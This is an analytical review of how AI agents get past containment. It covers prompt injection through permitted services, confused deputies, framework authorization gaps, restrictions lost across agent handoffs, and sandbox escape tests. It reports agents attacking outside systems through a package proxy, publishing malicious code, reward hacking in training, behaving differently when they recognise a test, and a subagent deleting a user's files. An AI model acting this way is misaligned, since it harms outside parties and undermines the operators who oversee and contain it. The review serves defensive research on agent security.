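The thesis is that an agent can cause effects elsewhere through a system it is permitted to contact, even when the egress filter works correctly. A broader version, which does not require a filter, is that permission to contact a system or a person can be enough for an agent to cause effects it could not cause directly.

| Incident | Was a filter or similar limit in force? | Did it hold? | What produced the outside effect? | Bearing |
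|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Yes | Yes, against direct connections | The package proxy, then other deputies | Supports the thesis |
| Link-shortening services | Yes, in the fetching tool | No, the agent got around it | The fetching tool, following a redirect | Probably supports the thesis |
| AISI's test | No, access was open by design | Does not apply | The agent, which tried to induce a maintainer to act | Supports the broader version |
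| Police tip | No site restriction suited the task | Does not apply | The police website, which stored the tip | Supports the broader version |
| Irregular's tests | No, by mistake | Does not apply | The agents directly, and in one case systems that installed a package | Mostly does not bear on it |

The thesis therefore rests mainly on one well-documented AI incident and the longer history of SSRF and confused deputies. The link-shortening cases add a little support, because the limit in them failed for a similar reason, although it was inside a tool and not a network filter.

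An ordinary allowlist would not necessarily have prevented the AISI and Philadelphia incidents. If AISI had restricted its agents to a few sites for downloading tools, GitHub would have been an obvious one to include. An agent whose allowlist included the police website could still have sent the tip. A rule against submitting anything would probably have prevented both incidents, so they are stronger evidence against filters that check only the destination than against filtering in general.

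Irregular's cases, if anything, support using egress filters, since a working one would have stopped the direct attacks. Anthropic notes that checking every path to the internet before the tests would have helped expose the fault. A missing filter is much easier to discover than a deputy, because an operator can find it by trying to open an outside website from the test machine.

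## What changes when the induced system is itself an AI agent?

In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 tried to get a maintainer to accept malicious code and wrongly inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent. If it had been right, one agent would have been trying to use another as its deputy. Agents are convenient deputies because operators give them access to mailboxes, payment services and files, and have them act on text that others wrote. That text can be a request from another agent, or an email or web page whose author never contacts the agent.

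*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes how one agent could induce another to act. A user lets an agent summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user had authorised only reading, and the finance agent pays, using a valid credential. The payment service can confirm who is calling, but it cannot detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

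An email that induces a finance agent to make a payment is a prompt injection, and it meets all four conditions in *Proof-of-Continuity*. The email's author cannot make payments from the account, but the finance agent can. The email's text serves as the request, and the agent makes the payment in response.

### Why Hardy's repair is not enough

Hardy could repair his compiler by having each customer supply permission to write to the output file along with its name. The compiler's code kept its own instructions separate from the program it was compiling, so a customer could not redirect the output by writing a sentence in that program. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next.

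The best-known statement of this problem is David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older flaw in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can fix SQL injection at its root by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Language models have no such fix, so David C suggests treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can mitigate a classical confused deputy, but with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack.

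*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that a full repair would require knowing which input caused an action, where that input came from and what goal the action serves, because whether the action is authorised depends on all three. The same words telling an agent to delete a file can appear in a request from the file's owner and in a document from a stranger. A programmer can trace which input led an ordinary program to delete the file, but for an agent this has to be inferred from the workings of a neural network, which nobody can yet do reliably.

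Developers have tried training models to give trusted text priority over untrusted text. According to the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), this reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, and researchers have tested it mainly on models outside deployed agents. Processing untrusted text in a separate context works better but makes it harder for the agent to combine information from several sources.

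Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that even a perfect separation would be insufficient, because an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden flow of information looks legitimate. A defender who tightens the rules to prevent this will also block legitimate flows. The argument applies to people too, since a good enough story can fool a careful employee. It doesn't show that all agents are equally easy to fool.

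Hardy's approach is still useful. An agent that can access only one customer's file cannot overwrite the billing records, however confused it gets. But the operator can no longer be sure that an agent with two kinds of access will use each for its proper purpose. David C therefore recommends ordinary software safeguards that limit what the system can do, and passes on a rule from an online discussion that while a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have only the access its owner would give the stranger. This is safe but restrictive, because people often want an assistant to act on the emails it reads.

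### Do agent frameworks check each call?

Developers usually build agents with a framework, software that passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe, a payments company.

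All three let a developer choose which tools the agent can use. Mellafe Zuvic calls this capability gating, although these "capabilities" are entries in a list of allowed tools, not the unforgeable references that Hardy proposed. By default, none of the three checks whether a call is authorised with the specific values it contains. If the developer includes a refund tool, the framework may check that the amount is a number and the account is text, but not whether this customer should get this refund. An egress filter similarly doesn't check whether a request it allows through should be made.

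Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph by running it with a scripted agent in place of a model. They inspected the code of two more frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found no built-in authorisation there either. By their reading, the specification of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, offers more protection. It ties each access token to one server, so another server cannot reuse it, but it has no way to narrow access as one agent passes work to another. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells a product for this problem, but Mellafe Zuvic's independent audit supports their finding about LangGraph.

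The missing check matters only if models make calls they should not. Mellafe Zuvic reports tests of 27 models whose input contained an unauthorised request presented as part of the user's task. The 12 low-cost models attempted the forbidden action at a mean rate of 0.603, and the 15 flagship models at 0.189. Individual models ranged from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which never attempted it, to GPT-4o mini, which did so every time. The tests measured attempts in a sandbox, not successful attacks on real companies. The difference is still worrying because companies have a financial reason to use cheap models for high-volume work such as customer support.

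Mellafe Zuvic also built ScopeGate, a check between the model and its tools. It blocks any tool without a policy, any restricted value that is not on an approved list and any payment above a ceiling. For some actions it also requires a key that prevents accidental repetition. The operator writes the policy in advance, and no model output may influence it. In a demonstration with real LangChain code and a simulated merchant, LangChain without ScopeGate changed the merchant's payout account to an attacker's. ScopeGate blocked the same call because the attacker's account was not on the approved list.

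ScopeGate allowed none of 48 fixed test cases. In a second test, a model attacked it over 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal, and ScopeGate allowed none of the 29 unauthorised calls that resulted. It also blocked none of ten legitimate calls. But 29 is a small number. If each attempt had independently had a 10% chance of getting through, the chance of seeing no successes would still be about

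0.9^29 ≈ 5%

The attempts were not really independent, so this is only a rough guide. The fixed cases had already exposed one mistake in an earlier version of ScopeGate, which accepted a payment amount that was not a valid number. The check is also software, so it may have flaws too.

The study is also limited because one person designed the attack tests, the audit and the defence. The main comparisons used one set of single-turn scenarios, and all the payments were simulated. The finding about the frameworks' defaults is the most solid because anyone can read the same code.

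Even a flawless check of individual calls can miss a problem that builds up over several calls. In *EAIR*, a study of simulated company workflows (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), several service agents dealt with the same customer. Each could give compensation up to its own limit, but the company also capped the total. In 47 of 60 runs, the agents together exceeded that cap. To prevent this, a check would need a record of earlier payments as well as the details of the current one.

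### Which defences worked in *Silent Egress*?

Per-call checks address misuse of tools the agent is meant to have. A confused agent may also send confidential data to a destination it should never contact, which an ordinary egress filter can help prevent. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested for such leaks at eBay with a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B. In each of 480 runs, a user asked the agent to summarise a web page that contained hostile text. The agent sent confidential data to the researchers' server in 423 of them, compared with none of 120 runs using harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer shown to the user contained no sign of a problem.

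The researchers then compared defences in one version of the test, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Instructions to ignore commands in web content | 67% | 67% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both the instructions and the tags | 57% | 57% |
| Allowlist of domains | 100% | 0% |
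| Filter for suspicious addresses and redirects | 83% | 0% |
| Filter for sensitive keywords | 23% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text, such as passwords | 0% | 0% |

With the allowlist, the agent was just as confused as before and tried to send the data every time, but the filter blocked every attempt. The tags were meant to add the separation between instructions and data that models lack, but this model ignored them.

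The other filters' perfect scores are less informative. The address filter looked partly for suspicious words, and the test server's address seems to have contained one of them. The last two filters could act only after the agent had tried to send something, so it is unclear why attempts fell so far. If these two filters had nothing to block, their scores don't show that they work.

Lan and colleagues favoured the attacker by putting the confidential data directly in the model's input and keeping the operator's instructions very brief. They suggest that stronger models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more faithfully. Mellafe Zuvic's results suggest the opposite, since flagship models attempted forbidden actions less than a third as often as cheap ones. The 88% success rate is therefore probably a poor guide to how the best current agents would behave. The contrast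 between asking a model to behave and blocking its connections is more likely to hold for those agents, because the filter does not depend on the model's cooperation.

The allowlist would not have stopped the false payment in the invoice example, because the agent misused a service it was allowed to contact. Lan and colleagues also caution that attackers can route data through legitimate sites, including trusted sites that redirect visitors elsewhere.

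### How restrictions get lost between agents

Many systems now have one agent plan a job and others carry out parts of it. Each handover involves a new description of the task, which may leave out what the user had forbidden even when there is no attacker.

In another of Ma and colleagues' workflows, a specialist agent with access to restricted records answered questions that a second agent relayed for an employee who was entitled to only some of the information. Restricted details reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs, and the failure occurred with all ten models tested. The specialist acted as a confused deputy, using its access on the employee's behalf without ever asking what the employee was allowed to see, though it could have. The relaying agent passed on 70 of the 73 improper disclosures it received.

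*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the same problem on a larger scale, with 600 simulated office tasks. In each, the user asked for preparatory work and reserved certain actions for later approval. For example, an agent might be asked to draft a referral letter while also having a tool that could fax it.

A single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, averaged over five models. Groups of agents working as equals did so in 0.7%. When a supervising agent divided the work among others, the rate was 11.7%, rising from 2.7% with one level of supervision to 19.8% with three. These supervised groups also finished more of the required work, so an operator who measured only completed tasks would prefer them.

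Groups of eight agents of equal rank stayed below 1%, so the number of agents was not the main cause. More than 70% of lost restrictions disappeared at the first handover, whether the hierarchy had one level or three. Deeper hierarchies did not lose restrictions more often, but they gave agents more opportunities to act after a restriction was lost.

Putting a good model at the top of the hierarchy did not solve this. When GPT-5.6 Sol filled every role, agents took reserved actions in about 1% of tasks, even though Sol often failed to pass the restriction on. When Sol was in charge of a cheaper model, GPT-5.4 Nano, the rate was 24.9%. The missing instructions had been harder to notice in the all-Sol hierarchy because Sol tended to avoid reserved actions without being told to. Xu and colleagues compare this with a July 2026 case in which a user asked OpenAI's Codex to clean up one project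 folder and one of its subagents deleted most of the user's home directory.

The tasks were synthetic, and the researchers used a language model to judge whether each handover preserved a restriction. They identified reserved actions with fixed rules, so the figures for those actions are more reliable.

### Can the restriction travel with the task?

Xu and colleagues tested two ways to keep the restriction in force. In the first, a separate agent reads only the user's original request and the list of tools, then writes a policy. Software checks every call against that policy, regardless of what the agents have since told each other. This method reduced reserved actions with every combination of models and lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points overall. In the second, each agent passes a policy to the next and may narrow it but not widen it. This method eliminated reserved actions,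 but at its worst it blocked 54.5% of the calls the work required and reduced completion by 36.3 points. The agents withheld too much because they could not foresee what later agents would need.

Ma and colleagues fixed their disclosure problem by sending permissions along with the request. In 20 new runs with one model, no restricted information reached the employee, and the employee still got an answer every time. The permissions were tied to the employee's verified identity, and the agents did not write them. This is consistent with the previous result if permissions can safely travel with a task as long as the agents along the way cannot rewrite them.

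Researchers still disagree about who should write the policy. A language model writes it in the better of Xu and colleagues' two methods, but Mellafe Zuvic's rule for ScopeGate forbids this. Xu and colleagues' policy-writing agent does not read emails or web pages, so an outsider has little chance to influence it. But they did not test it against attackers, and an attacker might influence it if a user pasted a hostile document into the original request.

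*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) did test hostile instructions. Its software gives each agent a grant that specifies its purpose, the data it may handle and where that data may go. An agent can pass on a narrower grant but never a wider one, and cancelling a grant cancels everything derived from it. In simulated workflows using a small model, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the software and in 9 of 45 with it. All 45 harmless runs still succeeded.

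All nine remaining leaks came from a code-review task whose legitimate output was a publicly visible comment. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no check that ignores content could have prevented them, even if it considers who is acting, for what purpose, with what kind of data and to what destination. Such a check must treat a harmless comment and an otherwise identical one containing a secret the same way. Since it has to allow the harmless comment, it also allows the one with the secret. The same reasoning applies to an egress filter that checks only destinations.

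DelegateGuard also depends on the first grant being correct. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside destination to that grant, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded because the software enforced the grant as written.

Other proposals have less evidence behind them. Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker that issues short-lived, narrowing credentials to each agent. In 2,000 randomly generated scenarios, a compromised agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions instead of 8,100. The scenarios used no live model or real tools, so the figure describes the size of the permissions in the simulation, much as the worst-case bound did for the network in the earlier example. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes an architecture that would let a person delegate access to an agent with conditions, an expiry time and a limit on how many times agents may pass it on. Surapani and colleagues describe several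 similar schemes as early proposals that need common standards and cooperation from the services that would check the credentials.

That cooperation is hardest to get when the agents belong to different organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three kinds of system: those that one organisation governs, those that several organisations run under shared rules, and agents on the open internet with no central authority. As a system becomes more open, the deploying organisation can apply fewer of the necessary controls itself. A company can check its own agents' calls against the user's original request, but an outside agent that receives work from them may never see that request, and its owner decides what it checks.

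## How often do agents go outside their bounds, and what reduces it?

An indirect route out of a network does no harm until an agent uses it, so an operator also needs to know how often agents try. Most published figures come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests of their own models, usually in situations that made leaving attractive.

### Anthropic's Siren test

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) introduces a test of what agents do when their sandbox has a security flaw. Anthropic built 26 sandboxes, including containers and virtual machines, and deliberately weakened each one. The agent gets a routine software task, and something that would help with it is just outside the sandbox, such as a password, a file or a service that looks like the internet. The task never gives the agent permission to leave. The whole test runs inside a second,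 secure sandbox, so an agent that gets out of the first should not be able to affect real systems.

Many scenarios add pressure, such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* that the combinations produced more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, which Anthropic gave to six Claude models without the safeguards in its released products.

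According to a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, Siren separately scores whether an agent reaches outside the sandbox, whether it uses what it finds there, and whether that use is misaligned. An agent reaches outside if it accesses, or tries to access, anything beyond the sandbox. Anthropic counts use as misaligned only if no reasonable reading of the task would allow it. For example, an agent that lists the files in an outside folder has reached outside, and one that logs in with a password from that folder has probably committed misaligned use.

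The distinction is fair, since an agent may explore without precise information about where its boundary is. For containment, though, reaching outside the boundary can itself cause harm. OpenAI's agents knocked the package proxy offline just by sending it too much traffic.

The four newest models, Mythos 5.2 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5, reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Their rate of misaligned use was 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. According to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026), the newer models "fell for the honeypot" 0.6% to 1.6% of the time, which could lead readers to think they hardly ever left the sandbox.

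Faisal also reports a separate escape test with more than 1,800 scenarios. Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of them, Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. In both tests, there was a large improvement within one family of models.

Anthropic has not established why. O'Rahilly told Wired that the company had added examples of staying within bounds to its training, and that this "could be a driving factor".

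### What made Claude less likely to leave

Anthropic then changed the instructions and tools it gave the models. The table shows the effect on reaching outside, which is the broader measure.

| Change | Effect on reaching outside |
|---|---|
| Name the type of sandbox and list six rules about its boundary | 68% to 96% less often |
| Give the agent a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox | 7 to 33 percentage points lower |
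| Remove deadlines and warnings about cost | At most 6 points' difference |
| Remove text granting broad authority over the machine, or asking for a thorough search | 23 to 26 points lower in five of the six models |
| Combine the rules, the reporting tool and auto mode | 0% to 3.7% of scenarios remaining |

Auto mode, a feature of many Anthropic products, checks an agent's actions before they run. With all three measures in place, misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

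The wording of the task mattered much more than its urgency. Some of the agents that went outside their bounds had been told to search thoroughly, or told that they had broad authority over the machine, so they were arguably doing what the text encouraged. This helps operators, because rewriting an instruction is easier than retraining a model.

Operators still have to write the rule so that it covers deputies. An agent told only to stay inside its sandbox might not think a request to a package proxy breaks the rule, because it is allowed to contact the proxy. One of Anthropic's six rules avoids this problem by telling the agent to "stop and say so when the task needs something you were not given".

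*AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) reports that auto mode on its own blocked 96% to 100% of misaligned-use cases when Anthropic replayed them offline. A replay shows whether the check would have caught a recorded command, but not what the agent would have tried after the refusal. An agent that persists may find an action that the check allows.

Clear instructions worked less well for OpenAI, which had told its agents to use only the specified flaw in each task. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face anyway. Siren's tasks are routine work for a programmer, but OpenAI's agents had orders to break into something, so a request to hold back may have seemed to conflict with the job.

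### Why OpenAI's agents looked for other routes

Hard tasks were a large part of the reason. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the benchmark's creators had already said that some might be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up there than a solved one:

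(0.93 ÷ 198) / (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47 times

Working time probably contributed too. The agents rarely gave up, so those with unsolved tasks presumably worked longer and had more chances to find the board. OpenAI also found that participation could rise with reasoning effort, the amount of text a model may generate while working through a problem. Some agents were allowed to generate far more than OpenAI's public products permit.

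Testers can act on this without knowing how much each factor contributed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside evaluators to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle before they run it. It also asks them to state limits as instructions, for example by telling the agent not to access the internet instead of telling it that it has no access. Telling the agent it has no access doesn't forbid access, and if the agent finds that it does have access, it may start to doubt whether the systems it sees are real.

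Checking whether a task can be solved is harder outside a benchmark. Users often ask for things that turn out to be impossible because a link is broken or a file is missing. The first known attempt to get out through OpenAI's proxy came from a task like this.

### What training rewarded

The agents had also learned that workarounds earn rewards. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and a high score makes it more likely to behave the same way again. If the scoring software does not detect that the agent cheated, training makes the agent more likely to cheat again.

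OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The task included a service that ran the agent's inputs against the hidden library and returned the outputs. The agent found a flaw that let it place files where the library was stored, used this to access the original, copied it into its answer, and received a positive reward. Like the package proxy, the service was a permitted deputy with access the agent lacked, so training had rewarded the agent for exploiting this kind of arrangement.

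In another case, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the page had no way to do that. It found that its browser had administrator rights on the machine, used them to change the time directly, and was rewarded for this too.

OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that did most of the hacking and found that this kind of probing became more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

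A rising trend does not prove that the rewards caused it. Anthropic has stronger evidence from an experiment in which it trained a large model on 80 real training environments where cheating was possible. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

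The experiment used a much higher concentration of flawed environments than normal training would. When Anthropic reviewed its actual training environments in spring 2026, it flagged just over 10% for problems including broken tasks, configuration mistakes and opportunities to cheat. The experiment shows that flawed training can cause such behaviour, but not how much it contributed to any of the real incidents.

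### OpenAI's hundredfold reduction

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the rate "can drop over 100x" with the system prompt and harness from its products, compared with the lighter, more generic prompts it uses to evaluate research models. The system prompt is the model's standing instructions, and the harness is the software that runs the model as an agent.

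This result is promising but hard to interpret. The phrase "can drop" suggests a best case, not an average. OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, so the figure does not show which of them helped. OpenAI's report also names ChatGPT's harness in one place and Codex's in another. Still, the result is consistent with Siren's claim that what surrounds a model strongly affects whether it stays within bounds.

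A hacking test has to run without the filters that block dangerous cyber activity, but testers can still tell the agent which systems are off limits, because it can show its full skill on the permitted target. A clear statement of scope is therefore one of the easiest precautions to take in the tests where it matters most.

### From a tempting test to ordinary use

Siren's rates do not estimate how often Claude leaves its sandbox in everyday work, because every Siren scenario has a weakness and a reason to exploit it, and most real tasks probably have neither. If 1 in 1,000 ordinary tasks offered a similar opportunity and agents took it 30% of the time, they would leave the sandbox in 3 of every 10,000 tasks. The 1 in 1,000 is invented, and nobody has published a good estimate of the real figure. The real figure would also differ between operators, because a company with many old shared services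 offers more opportunities than one with a few well-maintained ones.

Counting real incidents can understate how often agents go outside their bounds. Dividing Anthropic's four serious incidents by the 481 million transcripts it searched gives about 1 in 120 million, but this is not a meaningful failure rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, left only 9.2 million transcripts that needed closer review. In the transcripts the scan ruled out, the agent may never have had a way out.

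The count also depends on how the transcripts were searched. Anthropic's first search, in July, missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, one of which contained the fourth incident. The wider search was for events at least as severe as the known ones, so an agent that reached outside and found nothing would not have been counted.

### Does the model know it is a test?

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and a test is less informative if the model behaves differently as a result. Anthropic audits its models by examining their internal workings as well as their answers. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1, reviewers connected the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. Anthropic's published results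 give little indication of how the awareness changed those choices, or whether it made them better or worse.

The evidence is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested the effect of adding one line to a task, telling the model that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Fable 5.2, a general-release Claude model, from 34% of runs to 7%, but barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment was quick and tentative, and it measured taking shortcuts, not leaving a sandbox, but it suggests that a newer model can look much safer when it is told that its behaviour is being measured.

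O'Rahilly told Wired that other experiments suggest the opposite, with Claude acting more responsibly when it thinks a scenario is real. Both could be true, because a model has a reason to behave well if it believes someone is grading its conduct, but may see no harm in attacking targets it believes are simulated, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's test. Siren could therefore understate or overstate the real risk, depending on which belief its scenarios encourage.

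XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. One credited better training, and the other pointed to the models' awareness of the evaluation. This matters in practice because only improvement from better training would carry over to a situation that the model believes is real.

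Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since a model can also mistake a real system for a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model has recognised that it is being tested.

### A low rate across many runs

Suppose 1 in 50 agents would try to get out. An operator running 50,000 agents should then expect about 1,000 attempts. Reducing the rate a hundredfold would still leave about 10 expected attempts, and if the agents act independently, the chance of no attempts would be less than 1 in 20,000. To have a 99% chance of none, the operator would need a rate of about 1 in 5 million. Not every attempt succeeds, but OpenAI's agents showed that one success can be enough when other agents can copy it.

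A test of Siren's size cannot confirm a rate that low. Suppose a model shows no misaligned use in 1,700 independent trials. A true rate of up to about 0.18% would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.0018)^1,700 ≈ 5%

At that rate, 50,000 similar runs would contain about 90 cases. Ordinary tasks should be less tempting than Siren's, so the real number would probably be much lower. But to show a rate below 1 in 5 million with the same confidence, Anthropic would need around 15 million trials without a single case.

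These calculations also assume that an agent encounters situations by chance. An attacker who writes text for the agent to read can search for the rare wording that works and then use it every time, so an average over 1,700 scenarios is a poor estimate of how often that attacker would succeed.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk from an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, and says safeguards and training have steadily reduced the likelihood. All the measures in the table also reduce the likelihood. They make an agent less likely to misuse a package proxy but don't change the proxy's connections, so the worst-case bound in the earlier worked example would still be eight.

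A guarantee has to hold whatever the agent decides, if its stated assumptions are true. If a package store has no connection to the internet, an agent cannot use it to get online, even if the agent is reckless or under an attacker's influence. The news site btw.media applied this standard to Anthropic's cyber tests. It argued that before restarting them, the company should ask whether its controls prevent a model from reaching an unauthorised system, not whether the model can tell that the system is real.

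## Which designs close the indirect routes, and at what cost?

Some designs remove a connection, and others rely on a program to refuse bad requests. In the earlier worked example, an agent could contact a package proxy and a practice target, and its worst-case bound also included three registries, the open internet, a log server and a database. The table applies each design separately to that original network.

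| Change | What leaves the worst-case bound | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 8 |
| Remove the package proxy | Proxy, registries, internet | 3 |
| Replace the proxy with a read-only store filled in advance | Registries, internet | 4 |
| Limit the proxy's outbound connections to the registries | Internet | 7 |
| Expose only the proxy functions that a client needs | Nothing | 8 |
| Give each agent its own login and storage | Nothing in this network, though it separates agents from each other | 8 |
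| Put the target in a closed network with the agent | Log server, database | 6 |
| Authorise each consequential call | Nothing | 8 |
| Bring packages in through a one-way hardware link | Registries, internet | 4 |

Three of the designs leave the total at eight. They may still prevent most misuse, but only as long as some piece of software works as intended.

### Removing or replacing the proxy

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company blocked its research containers from contacting Artifactory, the package proxy, on 20 July 2026. At first it also denied the containers all outbound connections. It later removed Artifactory from that environment completely.

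Removal works even if the proxy's software has unknown flaws, because the agent cannot exploit a program it cannot contact. But it is sufficient only if nothing else offers a similar way out. WebCache, OpenAI's service for web content, had offered one in May, so OpenAI also deleted the private network links between the containers and WebCache.

Anthropic asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models to go nearly as far. By default, it wants cyber tests to have no internet access and only one outside connection, to the interface through which the agent's model runs. It also asks testers to keep the keys for that interface outside the sandbox and to verify the configuration before every evaluation. Even this connection needs care, because an interface that could also search the web for its callers would be a deputy with internet access.

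Without a package service, an agent can use only the software installed beforehand. This is fine for many fixed tests, but it would stop a coding assistant that turns out to need another component halfway through a job.

A read-only store is less restrictive, because it can hold thousands of packages, including ones the agent may not need. The operator has to choose them in advance and make sure no agent can change them. Making the store read-only doesn't make its contents safe. A store filled while the malicious package that Mythos 5 published was on PyPI could have included it. An operator can wait a few days before copying new releases, but then security fixes also arrive late.

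### Did the agents need a live proxy?

Jason Keirstead criticized OpenAI's live proxy as unnecessary. He told The Stack that an agent that needs a package nobody had foreseen should send a request to people or other agents outside the sandbox, who would then put the package in a read-only location.

This would be slow with many agents. Suppose that 1 in 20 of 20,000 agents asks for a missing package, and that a person needs five minutes to check each request:

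1,000 × 5 minutes ≈ 83 hours

These numbers are invented, and many agents would probably want the same package. With a fixed benchmark such as ExploitGym, staff could do most of this work once, perhaps after a trial run to see what agents ask for. Training is harder because the tasks keep changing.

Handing the approvals to another agent would be faster, but that agent would be a deputy reading text from the agent it was supposed to restrict. It would be safer to use ordinary software that accepts only a package's name and version and checks them against fixed rules.

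OpenAI's case for live access was that some of its work needed browsing or packages. It says its controls "balanced security and utility" given the threat as it then understood it. This reasonably justifies having some package service, but not letting that service connect to the whole internet. OpenAI removed the proxy soon after it discovered the attack, which suggests that at least some of its research could continue without it.

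The argument for live access is stronger in tests of what an attacker could do. Attackers can look things up and download tools, so a test that forbids both may make a model seem less dangerous than it is. AISI gave its agents internet access for this reason, "mirroring the tools an attacker would have". A government that relied on an artificially low score might be unprepared for real attacks.

A realistic test doesn't always need the real internet. Testers can copy documentation and common tools into a closed network, which gives the agent much of what an attacker would use. They lose obscure pages and the live services that a real attacker might exploit, but letting an agent attack those services just to make a score more accurate would be hard to justify.

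AISI has since moved towards the closed approach. Before resuming its highest-risk tests, it tightened its controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its evaluations and their environments. By late October, according to Anthropic, internet access was no longer standard in AISI's cyber testing. Anthropic still allows evaluations that need the internet, but for its unreleased models it first works with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its declared scope.

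Practice in high-risk cyber tests has moved most of the way to Keirstead's position, but the argument for some live service is still strong for ordinary agents that write software.

### Narrowing what the proxy can do

An operator who keeps a live proxy can limit its outbound connections to the registries it serves, as GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) recommends. GitLab, which sells tools to software developers, warns that the same problem affects any system that runs code behind an allowlist, including the machines that automatically build and test programs.

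Such a limit, if enforced outside the proxy, would have stopped OpenAI's agents from using the proxy to contact Hugging Face or Modal.

The limit also works only if the registries are harmless destinations. Public registries accept new packages as well as serving existing ones, so an operator should block uploads. Most packages would still install, but those that fetch extra files from other sites during installation would fail until somebody added the files to the store or the sites to the list.

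GitLab also advises blocking functions that a client never uses. A machine that only downloads packages doesn't need to change the proxy's configuration or use its administration tools. Blocking these functions requires little beyond finding out what each type of client needs and giving administrators a separate way in.

OpenAI's July repair shows why blocking functions with known flaws isn't enough on its own. According to OpenAI, the takeover on 13 July exploited the way the proxy processed one kind of software package. A package service has to process packages, so an operator can't switch off everything that might contain a flaw.

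GitLab suggests that if untrusted code can contact an internal service, the service's owner should secure it as if it were directly on the internet. Many internal services would fail to meet that standard, because their owners built them for colleagues.

### Shared logins and shared storage

OpenAI's agents built their first message board with a shared login. Giving each run its own login would make it easier to see which agent did what and let staff cut off one agent without disturbing the rest. OpenAI had listed poor attribution of network actions among the risks its environment was meant to address, and the shared login undermined that aim.

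Giving each agent its own login doesn't isolate the agents if they all still write to the same place. On 20 July, two weeks after OpenAI removed the shared login, responders had to disable 311 areas of the proxy's storage that agents had used for messages, and remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

Removing write permission may not be enough. A caching proxy keeps a copy of what its callers request, so one agent's request can change what another agent finds there. A store that no request can alter is more reliable, as is giving each run its own copy of the service, which staff delete afterwards. Separate copies use more storage and lose the main benefit of a cache, which is saving later callers the wait for a new download.

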